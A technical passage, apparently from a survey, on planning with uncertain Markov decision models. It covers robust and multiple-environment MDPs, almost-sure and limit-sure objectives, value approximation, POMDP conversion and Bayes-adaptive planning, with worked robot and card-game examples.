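The paper calls the procedures that answer these questions "force" *oracles*, because the rest of the algorithm does not depend on how they work. If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, solving them gives the answers in polynomial time. For an L1 ball, a short calculation is enough. Suppose the estimate is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and B contains only the third state. To avoid B, nature has to move 0.15 of probability from that state to the others, an L1 deviation of 0.30. If the ball's radius is below 0.30, the planner can force a positive probability of entering B.

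An L1 ball can also let nature assign positive probability to transitions that the estimate rules out. Nature can then create a positive probability of entering any set of states, including dead ends, so almost-sure guarantees are rarely possible. Some researchers therefore allow only distributions whose support lies within that of the estimate.

The *positive attractor* of a target is the set of states from which a player can force a positive probability of reaching it. To compute the planner's attractor, the algorithm starts with the target, adds every state from which the planner can force a positive probability of entering the current set, and repeats until nothing changes. It computes nature's attractor the same way, using the other oracle.

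To find the states from which the planner can reach the target almost surely, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the planner's attractor of the target. From any state outside it, nature can prevent the robot from ever reaching the target.
2. Compute nature's attractor of those outside states. From here, nature has a positive chance of trapping the robot.
3. Delete nature's attractor and every action that could lead into it. Stop when there is nothing to delete.

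Asadi and colleagues apply this to a chain of states s1, s2, s3 and s4, with s5 as the target. Moving on from s1, s2 or s3 leads either to the next state in the chain or to s5, each with a probability between about 0.36 and 0.64. The robot can also wait at s1 and s2, but not at s3, and s4 is a dead end. The first round deletes s4 and also s3, where the robot must move on and might reach s4. Moving on from s2 is now forbidden because it might lead to s3, so the robot can only wait there, and the second round deletes s2. The third round deletes s1 for the same reason. From s1, the robot can still reach the target with a guaranteed probability of about 0.74, but not 1.

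The algorithm makes $O(|S|^3)$ oracle calls, where $S$ is the set of states. For parity objectives, a recursive version makes $O(|S|^{d+2})$ calls, where $d$ is the highest parity number. This is polynomial when $d$ is fixed, as in repeated service, where $d = 2$. A more elaborate version needs only $|S|^{O(\log d)}$ calls.

For these sets, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide. If the planner can guarantee probabilities as close to 1 as desired, it has a single policy that guarantees exactly 1, and this policy is deterministic and needs no memory beyond the product state. After the algorithm deletes all the losing states, one policy has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps from every remaining state, whatever nature does. The resending argument then gives probability 1. The two notions differ in the duplicate-card game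 because the player can keep learning about a fixed model, while here nature can choose again at every step.

The result requires the uncertainty set to be *compact*, which for probabilities means that it includes its limit points. Suppose a door opens with probability p, where 0 < p ≤ 0.9 and p can change between attempts. If p is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the robot gets through with probability only about 0.42, although p is never 0. The closed interval [0.01, 0.9] rules this out because p can never fall below 0.01.

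Asadi and colleagues tested the reachability algorithm on 432 problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. They used Frozen Lake grids of up to 80 by 80 cells and standard MDPs with up to 10,000 states, and added L1, L2 and L∞ balls of several sizes. The baseline reduces each problem to a stochastic game and computes a long-run average reward. The reachability algorithm solved 426 problems and the baseline solved 81, but the baseline cannot handle L2 balls, which account for a third of the problems. On the 288 problems that both methods accept, the reachability algorithm solved 283 and the baseline solved 81. The baseline also computes an exact value, which is more than the question requires. On the problems that both solved, the reachability algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the baseline took more than 6.

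The experiments on parity objectives used grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, on which the agent has to alternate forever between resources at the left and right edges. The simple recursive version solved all 135 problems, while the version with the better worst-case bound solved 120.

### What probability one leaves out

Suppose a robot keeps trying to grip a parcel, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 in one model and 0.001 in another. In both models, it eventually succeeds with probability one. But the probability that it succeeds within 20 attempts is above 0.99999 in the first model and about 0.02 in the second. To reach a probability of 0.95, it needs 5 attempts in the first model and 2,995 in the second.

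Adding the deadline to the formula does not distinguish the models if the planner still requires probability one. No number of attempts before the deadline guarantees success, so the answer changes from "yes" in both models to "no" in both, even though the satisfaction probability is still above 0.99999 in one and about 0.02 in the other. The planner has to compute these probabilities to tell the models apart.

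A single very unlikely transition can also change the answer, as the slip at s4 did for repeated service. If just one of twenty experts' models allows such a slip, even once in a billion moves, no plan satisfies the formula almost surely in all twenty. The planner would need to know that the slip is impossible, and whether data can establish this is a separate question.

The analysis is still useful as a first step, and Suilen points out that probabilistic model checkers have long used it this way. In the hall with two notes, it rules out going through a door before finding a note. If there were several places to look, the planner could then choose among them by how quickly each is likely to produce a note, which does depend on the probabilities.

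## How high can one plan raise the satisfaction probability across a finite set of models?

If no policy satisfies the formula with probability one in every model, the planner can still look for the highest probability that one policy guarantees in all of them. This number is the *value* of the MEMDP:

$$\mathrm{val}(\varphi)=\sup_{\pi}\,\min_i\,\Pr_{M_i}^{\pi}(\varphi)$$

This value uses the worst-case criterion from the three-plan example, but π now ranges over all policies, including those that randomise and those that learn about the model during the run. The definition uses a supremum because sometimes no policy attains the value.

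### A value that no policy attains

In the duplicate-card game, the player can look at the top card of a reshuffled 53-card deck as often as they like before naming the card that appears twice. Chatterjee and colleagues' strategy is to look many times and name the card that came up most often. On each look, the duplicate comes up with probability 2/53 and every other card with probability 1/53. A standard tail bound shows that 2,640 looks are enough to name the right card with probability at least 0.99, whichever card is the duplicate. Each additional 710 looks reduce the error bound tenfold, so the value is 1.

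No policy reaches probability 1, though, because any sequence of cards that can appear in one of the 52 models can appear in all of them. A player who names a card after some sequence is therefore wrong with positive probability in the other 51 models, and a player who never names a card loses.

Another example is the hall that the probability-one algorithm rejected. Each time the robot looks for a note there, it finds one with probability 0.5 in model 1, where the parcel is on the left, and never in model 2, where the parcel is on the right. Suppose the robot looks up to ten times, goes left if it finds the note, and otherwise goes right. It always gets the parcel in model 2, and in model 1 it fails with probability $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. More looks bring this failure probability as close to zero as desired, so the value is again 1.

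### Where the planner can sample safely

The player loses nothing by looking at cards, because the game goes on as before. This situation generalizes to a *common end component*, a set of states and actions that is an end component in every model. A policy can stay in it for any number of steps and return to any of its states with probability 1, whichever model is true. Raskin and Sankur, who consider two models, call it a double end component. The component is *distinguishing* if some transition in it has different probabilities in different models.

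In a distinguishing component, the planner can repeatedly return to the state where the models differ, take the relevant action and count how often the transition occurs. After K trials it picks the model whose probability is closer to the observed frequency, and then follows the best policy for that model. Let η be the smallest non-zero difference between the two models' probabilities for the same transition. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its mean, the planner picks the wrong model with probability at most ε if

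$$K\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta^2}$$

Suppose the harmless test comes out positive with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2. Then η = 0.2, and keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires K = 231 trials. If the robot needs 20 steps on average to get back to the test, these trials take about 4,600 steps. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the same error bound requires about 23,000 trials.

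Raskin and Sankur conclude that memory of order (1/η²) log(1/ε) is enough to come within ε of probability 1 in both models, whenever the value is 1. But their proof for distinguishing components stores two counters, one for trials and one for occurrences, and the number of possible pairs grows as the square of that bound. In this example, a single counter is enough. If the robot tracks only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative results and stops when it reaches 12 in either direction, it errs with probability 0.008. It uses about 25 memory states and 59 tests on average.

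The guarantee holds relative to the best achievable probability in each model, not only in the worst one. If the best policy for model 1 achieves 0.9 in model 1 and the best policy for model 2 achieves 0.6 in model 2, the sampling policy achieves at least 0.9(1 − ε) in model 1 and 0.6(1 − ε) in model 2. Planning without knowing the model in advance therefore barely lowers the satisfaction probability.

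This changes if sampling can break the robot. Suppose each test does so with probability 0.01 in either model, and after testing the robot must choose between two final actions, one that succeeds only in model 1 and one that succeeds only in model 2. The robot survives 231 tests with probability of only about 0.10. The best policy tests until one result leads by five and then acts, which succeeds with probability 0.736 in both models. No policy has a higher average success probability across the two models, so 0.736 is also the highest possible worst-case probability.

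### Deciding whether the value is 1

A formula is limit-sure when the value is 1. Chatterjee and colleagues decide this for parity objectives by repeatedly reducing the problem to shorter lists of models:

1. The algorithm handles transitions that rule out a model as the probability-one algorithm does, except that a transition now leads to "win" whenever the value of the remaining models from the next state is 1.
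2. It finds the largest common end components. If one contains a transition with different probabilities, sampling can split the list into the models that share one probability and the rest. The component is winning exactly when the planner can win limit-surely on each part separately, and the algorithm then replaces it with "win".
3. For each model M, it computes the states from which the planner could win limit-surely if M were not on the list. Within those states, it looks for places where the planner can satisfy the formula with probability 1 in M. From such a place, the planner can try M's plan for a long time. If the run has not settled by then, M is probably not the true model, and the planner can drop it without having lost anything.
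4. It returns the states from which one policy almost surely reaches such a place in every model.

The hall passes in step 3. If the planner drops model 1, it can win in model 2 by going right, so the hall is safe for model 2. In model 1, a planner that keeps looking for the note wins with probability 1 and stays in the hall until it wins. The planner can therefore look for a long time and then drop model 1.

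If a common end component has the same transition probabilities in every model, the planner can't learn which model it is in by staying there. The proof shows that when such a component is part of a limit-sure plan, the planner can already satisfy the specification from it with probability exactly 1.

The problem is PSPACE-complete, like its probability-one version, and takes polynomial time for a fixed number of models. The running time now contains the factor $2^{2|E|}$ instead of $2^{|E|}$, where E is the set of models. For ten models, that is about a million instead of 1,024. Twenty expert models with only three distinct supports can no longer be reduced to three models, because the planner may learn from differences in their probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether another method could remove the number of models from the exponent.

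The algorithm uses the probabilities only to check which are zero and which are equal, so a tiny difference between models can make the value jump. Suppose the robot in the hall has no notes, only a harmless test that comes out positive with probability 0.5 in both models. The test can't help it tell the models apart, so the best it can do is pick a door at random, by a coin toss or by the outcome of one test, and the value is 0.5. If one expert changes 0.5 to 0.500001, the value becomes 1, but the bound above then gives about nine trillion tests for an error of 0.01. A planner who finds that the value is 1 should compute K before relying on it.

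### Randomisation and unlimited memory

When the value is 1, a policy can come arbitrarily close to it without randomising. When it is below 1, randomisation can be necessary, as in Raskin and Sankur's example with a guarantee of 0.5. Randomisation is also necessary in the hall if it contains neither notes nor a test, because any policy that does not randomise then fails with certainty in at least one of the models.

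Raskin and Sankur also construct a case in which the best policy needs unlimited memory. As before, the planner gathers evidence by repeating an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the two models, but here the evidence stops at random, when the run moves to a final state. The planner must then choose between two actions, each of which suits one model.

Suppose that in each round the robot stays put with probability 0.5 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2, takes a detour with probability 0.4 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2, and moves to the final state with probability 0.1 in both. The best policy picks the action for model 1 if the robot has stayed put more often than it has taken the detour, picks the action for model 2 if it has taken the detour more often, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal. It succeeds with probability 0.612 in both models. No policy with finite memory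 matches this exactly, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit, and a policy that loses track of it will sometimes pick the action for the less likely model.

Limiting a policy's memory can have very little effect on its success probability. Here, a counter that stops at a lead of ten in either direction lowers that probability by less than 0.001. Raskin and Sankur prove that finite-memory policies can come as close as desired to any combination of probabilities that some policy achieves in the two models.

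### Why values below 1 are hard to compute

Deciding whether one plan can reach given probabilities in two models is NP-hard, even without cycles, because it can encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same product. For example, 2, 3 and 6 can be split into {2, 3} and {6}.

The puzzle becomes a row of rooms, one for each number v. Each room has two doors, and which one is useful depends on the model. The useful door leads to the target with probability 1 − 1/v and otherwise to the next room, while the other door always leads to the next room. The robot fails if it leaves the last room without reaching the target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 6. In the rooms for 2 and 3, the robot picks the door that is useful in model 1, and in the room for 6 it picks the door that is useful in model 2. It misses the target with probability 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 in model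 1 and 1/6 in model 2, so it succeeds with probability 5/6 in both.

Each number counts in exactly one model, so without randomisation the two probabilities of missing always multiply to 1/36. Their sum is therefore at least 1/3, and exactly 1/3 only if both are 1/6. Randomising only averages such sums, so it cannot bring both probabilities down to 1/6 when there is no equal split. The numbers 2, 3 and 4, for example, have no equal split. Their target would be a success probability of 1 − 1/√24, or about 0.796, in both models, but the robot can guarantee at most about 0.792.

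The difference in this example is only 0.004, so an approximate answer might be enough. In the *gap problem*, the planner specifies a probability α and a tolerance ε. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some policy guarantees α in every model, and "no" if every policy falls below α − ε in some model. In between, it may answer either way. Raskin and Sankur prove that the gap problem is NP-hard too. But the tolerance in their proof shrinks as the product of the numbers grows, so the result does not rule out a fast method for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01.

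The recursion for value 1 does not work for lower values. When a transition rules out a model, the algorithm for value 1 only has to check whether the planner can still win. Below 1, the planner may have to choose between a continuation that succeeds with probabilities (0.9, 0.5) in the two remaining models and one that succeeds with (0.5, 0.9). The better choice depends on how well the policy does in those models on all its other branches.

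### How the approximation works

Chatterjee and colleagues solve the gap problem for any number of models in double exponential space. They show that a policy with bounded memory can approximate any policy to within ε in every model, and then search the policies within that memory bound. Raskin and Sankur did the same for two models.

The proof first collapses every largest common end component whose probabilities are the same in all models. Transitions inside such a component give no information about which model is correct, so a policy only needs to choose between staying forever, if that satisfies the formula, and leaving.

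After this step, a long run almost always gives the planner information or reaches a final state, where nothing remains to decide. The information comes from entering a distinguishing component, where the planner can sample as much as it wants, or from repeatedly taking actions whose transition probabilities differ between the models. A run cannot avoid all of these for long, because a set of states where it could would be a common end component with nothing to learn, and the proof has already collapsed those.

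The bounded policy follows the original policy for a fixed number of steps and stores the entire history. It then compares the observed frequencies with each model's predictions, drops the models that fit badly and continues with a policy for the remaining ones. Each stage removes at least one model, so the process ends after at most as many stages as there are models.

The original policy may choose actions based on earlier outcomes. For example, it might repeat an action with two equally likely outcomes until the second one occurs, and then never take that action again. Whether the next trial takes place depends on the earlier results, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent trials does not apply. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the deviations from the expected frequency are still uncorrelated, which is enough for Chebyshev's weaker inequality. This requires more samples. The number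 grows as k³/(εη²) for k different transitions, whereas the dependence on ε was only logarithmic for one transition in a safe component.

The memory bound is too large for practical use. For two models with ten states, two actions, a smallest probability of 0.1, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, Raskin and Sankur's construction copies the original policy for more than 10¹⁷ steps and needs a separate memory state for each possible history. Still, the result shows that an algorithm exists, whereas for POMDPs the gap problem and the question of whether the value is 1 are both undecidable.

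### Is a list of models a special POMDP?

Suilen, like Raskin and Sankur, describes MEMDPs as special POMDPs in which the planner sees the state but not which transition function is in force. Chatterjee and colleagues, however, call the two incomparable. A POMDP can hide new information throughout the run, while a MEMDP hides only the initial choice of model, but a POMDP cannot express an adversarial choice of model. As evidence, they point out that POMDP policies never need to randomise, while MEMDP policies sometimes do.

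During a run, a list of models is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, but the two problems have different objectives. The POMDP maximizes the satisfaction probability averaged over the models, while the list problem maximizes the lowest probability in any model. In the hall with neither notes nor a test, "always go left" achieves the POMDP's optimal probability of 0.5 when the models have equal weights. Across the list it guarantees 0, and only the coin toss guarantees 0.5.

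For finitely many models, the minimax equality implies that the value of the list equals the lowest optimal value of the POMDP over all choices of weights. A planner can therefore compute this value with a POMDP solver, but the policy the solver returns may not guarantee that value across the list.

### Computing policies in practice

To convert a list of models into a POMDP, the planner pairs each state with the index of a model and gives each model an initial weight. The policy's only observation is the state. Twenty models with 1,000 product states each give 20,000 pairs, but the policy has to track only the current state and the 20 weights. After each transition, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding model gave to that transition. In the fragile-robot example, the policy that stops at a lead of five does so when one model's weight reaches 0.88. Suilen notes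 that Arming and colleagues used this conversion for parametric MDPs, whose transition probabilities contain unknown parameters. They treated each parametric MDP as a MEMDP and solved it as a POMDP.

The conversion also helps to check how close a policy is to optimal. For any weights, an upper bound on the POMDP's optimal value is also an upper bound on the value of the list. For any policy with finite memory, the lowest satisfaction probability across the models is a lower bound on that value. If the two bounds are close, the planner can stop, even though computing the exact value is infeasible in general.

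Another option is to fix the number of memory states in advance. Raskin and Sankur write the search for reachability as a system of equations. Let $p_{s,m}(a,m')$ be the probability that the policy takes action a and switches to memory state m′ when it is in state s with memory m. Let $x^i_{s,m}$ be the resulting probability of reaching the target in model i. Outside the target, and outside the states that cannot reach it under the policy, these satisfy

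$$x^i_{s,m}\;=\;\sum_{a,\,m'} p_{s,m}(a,m')\sum_{s'}\delta_i(s,a,s')\;x^i_{s',m'}$$

where $\delta_i(s,a,s')$ is the transition probability in model i. The unknowns p are the same in every model, which forces the policy to work without knowing which one is true. Since the equations multiply unknowns p by unknowns x, linear programming cannot solve them, but polynomial memory is enough. With 1,000 states, four actions and four memory states, the policy has 64,000 unknowns, and each model adds another 4,000.

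Once the policy is fixed, the equations for each model are linear and easy to solve. A local search can therefore compute the satisfaction probability in every model and adjust the policy's probabilities slightly to raise the lowest one. Policy-gradient methods for hidden models work this way. Every intermediate policy has a valid guarantee, but the search can stop at a local optimum, and the worst model can change from step to step. In the hall, a policy that goes left with probability 0.6 has its worst case in model 2, so the search lowers this probability until it falls below 0.5, when model 1 becomes the worst case.

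*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) combines simulation with exact checking for general POMDPs. Its program, CPLUS, queries a simulation-based planner for actions after various histories and generalises the results into a small finite-memory controller. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If that probability is too low, Storm returns a set of failing runs. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller's action differs from the planner's, corrects the controller there and tries again.

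In their example, a robot on a four-by-three grid sees only the colour of its cell and has to stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The first controller always moves right, and the checker finds that the robot leaves the grid after four successful moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The corrected controller, which has four memory states, moves right three times and then goes up and down between safe cells. This keeps the robot safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

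CPLUS may fail to find a controller. No method can avoid this in general, because it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that exceeds a given safety threshold. But any controller CPLUS returns has passed the exact check. For a list of models, the planner could run the same check in each model separately to get a worst-case guarantee. However, the controllers are deterministic, because Chakraborty and colleagues optimise a single probability, for which randomising does not help. In the hall with neither notes nor a test, every deterministic controller has a worst-case satisfaction probability of 0, so the planner would have to add the coin toss.

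## What changes when each model carries a probability?

A planner that can say how likely each candidate model is can maximise the average satisfaction probability over the models instead of the lowest one. For a finite list with weights, this is the expected satisfaction probability from the three-plan example. For a continuous range of models, an integral replaces the sum:

$$\int \Pr_M^{\pi}(\varphi)\;b(M)\,dM$$

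Here b is the planner's *belief*, a probability distribution over models. It starts as a prior, and the planner updates it to a posterior using data from trials before the run or from the run itself. The true model stays the same throughout the run.

### Updating the belief

For an action with several possible next states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per next state, and its density at the probabilities $(p_1,\dots,p_k)$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i-1}$. If the robot tries the action repeatedly and lands $n_i$ times in state $i$, the likelihood is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$. Multiplying the prior density by this likelihood gives, after normalizing, another Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha_i+n_i$ in place of $\alpha_i$.

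Suppose 50 trials of "south" from the start of the robot grid end 40 times in s3, five times in s4 and five times in s1. A Dirichlet prior with parameters (1, 1, 1), which makes all distributions over the three states equally likely, gives a posterior with parameters (41, 6, 6). The posterior mean is 41/53 ≈ 0.774 for s3 and 6/53 ≈ 0.113 for each of the others. A uniform prior on the chance of landing in s4 alone gave 6/52, or about 0.115. The results differ slightly because the Dirichlet prior gives each of the three states a mean probability of 1/3, while the uniform prior gives s4 a mean probability of 1/2.

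Wijesuriya and Abate (2019), in *Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Data-Efficient Verification of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use the Beta distribution, which is the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. They pool the counts from transitions that share an unknown parameter. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, for example, a slip in one cell changes the belief about every cell. With a separate Dirichlet prior for each cell, it would change the belief about that cell only.

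For a finite list of models, the planner reweights the models after each transition, as in the POMDP conversion, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. PRISM's *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*, a set of course slides, has an example with a robot moving through water. The five models are still water and a north, south, west or east current, with weight 0.2 each. Moving north from s0 to s1 succeeds with probability 1 in still water and in the west current, and with probability 0.8 in the other three. The predicted chance of success is therefore

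$$0.2\,(1+1+0.8+0.8+0.8)=0.88$$

If the move succeeds, the weights of still water and the west current each rise to 0.2/0.88 ≈ 0.227, and the other three weights fall to 0.16/0.88 ≈ 0.182. If the robot stays at s0, which is possible only in the south current, that model's weight becomes 1, and the predicted chance that the next move north succeeds is 0.8.

### Why averaging the models first gives the wrong answer

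The earlier example of a move that has to work twice showed that a single MDP with averaged probabilities can give the wrong answer. The same happens with a continuous prior. Suppose a formula requires an action to succeed twice, and its success probability p is fixed but unknown, with a uniform prior on [0, 1]. For a given p, both attempts succeed with probability p², so the expected satisfaction probability is

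$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=\tfrac13$$

The averaged model gives each attempt a success probability of 1/2 and the formula a probability of 1/4. It treats the attempts as independent, but a first success is evidence that p is high. After one success the posterior mean of p is 2/3, so the formula's probability is 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3.

The averaged model can also be too optimistic. If the formula requires a success followed by a failure, the correct probability is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, but the averaged model again gives 1/4. The error can be much larger over infinite runs. Suppose two models are equally likely, and a door opens with probability 0.5 per attempt in one and never opens in the other. A robot that keeps trying eventually gets through with probability 0.5. In the averaged model, the door opens with probability 0.25 on every attempt, so the robot eventually gets through with probability 1.

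Averaging the models also hides the benefit of learning which one is correct. In the hall with two notes, looking for the note first succeeds with probability 1 in both models. In the averaged model, each door leads to the parcel half the time, whatever the note says, so no policy succeeds with probability above 0.5.

The means are enough when no run uses the same unknown distribution more than once and the prior treats the distributions as independent, since the expected value of a product then equals the product of the expected values. The repeated-service formula on the robot grid meets these conditions if "south" at the start is the only unknown, because the robot takes that action once and never returns. The answer of 1/4 would also be correct if the two successes had to happen in different cells with independent priors, or if a new p were drawn before each attempt.

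### Making the belief part of the state

The averages become correct if the planner recomputes them after every observation. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* does this by adding the belief to the state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the general construction for discounted reward, in which a state is the whole history of states and actions. For a formula, let x be a state of the product and b the current belief. The highest expected probability of reaching a target satisfies

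$$V(x,b)=\max_a\sum_{x'}\bar p_b(x'\mid x,a)\;V(x',b')\qquad\text{for } x \text{ outside the target}$$

where $\bar p_b$ is the average transition probability under b, and b′ is the belief after the robot has seen the move from x to x′. If all models have the same support, the planner can use their common accepting end components as the target for any LTL formula.

The equation has no separate reward for learning, so information raises the value only if it can lead to a better action later. In the earlier example, the test comes out positive with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2. The robot then chooses between two final actions, one that succeeds only in model 1 and one that succeeds only in model 2. If model 1 has weight 0.7, the robot without the test picks the action for model 1 and succeeds with probability 0.70.

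One test does not raise the success probability here, because model 1 is still more likely after a negative result, with a weight of 0.61. Two tests do not raise it either, since model 1 still has a weight of 0.51 after two negative results. Model 2 becomes the better choice only after three negative results, when its weight is 0.59. Having three tests available raises the success probability to 0.72.

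If each test also breaks the robot with probability 0.01, always running three tests lowers the success probability to 0.699, which is worse than not testing. But after one positive result, any remaining tests cannot change the decision. A policy that stops at the first positive result, or after three tests if there is none, succeeds with probability 0.709. A Bayes-adaptive planner finds such stopping rules because it accounts for the belief that would follow each possible result.

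### Parametric models solved as partially observable ones

*Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) applies the POMDP conversion to MDPs with unknown parameters, using a chosen finite set of parameter values. The paper proves that a policy has the same expected probability of reaching the target in the parametric MDP and the POMDP.

Their main example, the learner, has one unknown probability p. The run passes through state a with probability p or state b with probability 1 − p, then reaches state c, where the planner chooses between two actions. The first action reaches the target with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Under a uniform prior over p, a policy that depends only on the current state succeeds half the time on average. A policy that also depends on the earlier state can choose the first action after a and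 the second after b. It then succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)² for a given p, which averages 2/3 under the same prior.

In a second version the planner can go back and observe again before choosing. With ten evenly spaced values of p, Arming and colleagues obtained these results from an exact POMDP algorithm:

| Observations before choosing | Expected probability of success | Solving time |
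|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.003 s |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.08 s |
| 7 | 0.752 | 2.1 s |
| 13 | 0.762 | 30 s |

A planner given p would reach 0.778, so a single observation provides most of the possible gain from learning. A second observation adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

The computed success probability also depends on the number of parameter values in the grid. With one observation, it is 1 for two values (0 and 1), 0.75 for five, 0.703 for ten and 0.667 for a thousand. The same policy is optimal each time, but a coarse grid puts too much weight on the extreme values of p, where guessing is easy. Reporting the five-value result as the expected satisfaction probability under a uniform prior would overstate it by 0.08.

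Arming and colleagues found the exact algorithm too slow for their other two examples, so they used an approximate one that computes values only for a sample of beliefs. The POMDP had 1,000 states for a robot on a three-by-three grid with two unknown parameters, and 1,365 for a protocol by which processes reach agreement. Running time grew exponentially with the number of steps in both examples. Arming and colleagues also point out that in many standard benchmarks the best policy is the same for every parameter value. On such benchmarks, the weights affect the predicted probability but not the plan.

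### Plans that do not learn during the run

In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) look for one policy that maximises the weighted average of total reward across the models and depends only on the current state and time step. They call this the non-adaptive problem. They restrict the policy this way because a doctor following a treatment guideline needs a simpler rule than one that depends on the patient's whole history. Reaching a target before a deadline fits their setting, since the planner can give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

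One case study of the multi-model approach looks at medication for blood pressure and cholesterol in patients with type 2 diabetes. Two established sources, the American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association risk estimator and the Framingham Heart Study equations, give conflicting estimates of a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. The best treatment depends on which estimates the doctor uses. The multi-model approach weights each source and produces a single treatment policy.

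The problem remains hard even for policies without memory. In the doctoral thesis that develops this work, Steimle proves that the non-adaptive problem is NP-hard and the adaptive one PSPACE-hard. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, cite NP-hardness results for finite and infinite horizons. Ordinary value iteration fails because the best action in a state depends on how likely each model is when the robot gets there, which depends on earlier actions.

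Steimle's fast approximation, Weight-Select-Update, works backwards from the last step. In each state it selects the action with the best weighted value across the models, then updates each model's value separately. Because it uses the original weights in every state, it can choose the worse action. Suppose two equally weighted models send the robot to a certain room with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In that room, action a succeeds with probability 0.6 in model 1 only, and action b with probability 0.8 in model 2 only. With the original weights, b looks better, by 0.4 to 0.3. But if the robot reaches the room, model 1 is probably the correct one, and a contributes 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.27 to the overall success probability, compared with 0.04 for b.

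The thesis finds exact solutions with branch and bound. The method first computes the best policy for each model separately, which gives an upper bound on what one shared policy can achieve. In the three-plan example with weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), this bound is 0.9225, while the best single plan, A, achieves 0.8725. The algorithm then forces the models' policies to agree on one action at a time and discards any branch whose bound is below the value of the best shared policy found so far. This was faster than the thesis's integer-programming methods.

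Steimle found little difference between the best adaptive and non-adaptive policies on randomly generated problems. The thesis also reports that the averaged model often leads to a near-optimal policy when the candidate models are close together, but less so when they are far apart. Both results concern reward over a limited number of steps, and the learner example shows that neither carries over to every formula. In that example, memory raises the expected satisfaction probability from 1/2 to 2/3, or from 1/2 to 1 when p can take only its two extreme values.

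### Cost and approximations

The number of possible beliefs grows quickly. With ten unknown probabilities, each for an action with two outcomes, and up to 50 trials in total, there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations of outcome counts. Planning with a finite list of models is also hard in general. Suilen cites a proof that maximising expected reward over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete in that case.

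A planner can approximate the posterior by drawing a finite number of models from it and planning for those. The resulting policy may fit the drawn models better than the posterior as a whole, so the planner should evaluate it on new draws. For a finite-memory policy, a model checker can compute the exact satisfaction probability in each new model. The average of these probabilities over 1,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.016.

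Drawing a single model and following its best plan takes even less computation, but the resulting plan does not include steps to find out which model is correct. In the hall with two notes, the best plan under either model is to go straight to the parcel. A planner that draws one of two equally likely models and follows its plan succeeds only half the time.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids listing the beliefs. It simulates many runs from the current situation and keeps, for every history h it visits and every action a, the average result $\hat Q(h,a)$. A common rule chooses the next action to simulate by maximising

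$$\hat Q(h,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_h}{n_{h,a}}}$$

where $n_h$ counts the visits to the history, $n_{h,a}$ counts how often the search chose a there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The Bayes-adaptive version in PRISM's slides, known as BAMCP, draws one model from the current belief for each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends. Models that fit a history well produce that history more often, so the averages reflect the posterior without an explicit update at every step.

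A simulated run stops after finitely many steps, so it cannot show whether the robot visits the goal infinitely often. If the models share their support, the planner can instead count the runs that reach an accepting end component within the step limit. The true probability of doing so is a lower bound on the probability of ever reaching one. But the search only estimates this probability, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that sampling-based planners provide no guarantee of correctness before deployment.

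For safety formulas, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any POMDP policy stays safe with probability above a given threshold, some finite-memory policy does too. The result also covers expected satisfaction over a weighted list of models, so the planner can use their program CPLUS to search for a finite controller. Such a controller needs only constant time per step during the run, whereas tree search must rerun its simulations before each action.

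### Choosing actions to settle a question about the system

Wijesuriya and Abate use a Bayes-adaptive MDP for a different purpose, to assess whether a partly known system meets a requirement such as "the probability of completing the task is at least 0.5". They choose actions that produce informative data. Their *confidence* is the posterior probability of the parameter values for which the requirement holds under every policy, which differs from the expected satisfaction probability. For the action that has to succeed twice, with p uniform, the expected satisfaction probability is 1/3. The confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.25 is 1/2, because that requirement holds exactly when p ≥ 0.5.

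Their planner earns a reward when the confidence C moves away from 0.5 in either direction:

$$\big|0.5-C_{t+1}\big|-\big|0.5-C_t\big|$$

The planner uses simulated runs to learn which actions to take, with a function that gives similar values to similar beliefs. After collecting real data, it updates the posterior and plans again.

The experiments used three simulated systems, each with two unknown parameters and uniform priors. One had six states, another modelled a fan in a smart building, and the third was an agreement protocol with 4,112 states. Wijesuriya and Abate compared their method with random actions and with the memoryless policies from *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017). They measured the squared error between the confidence and the correct answer (1 or 0).

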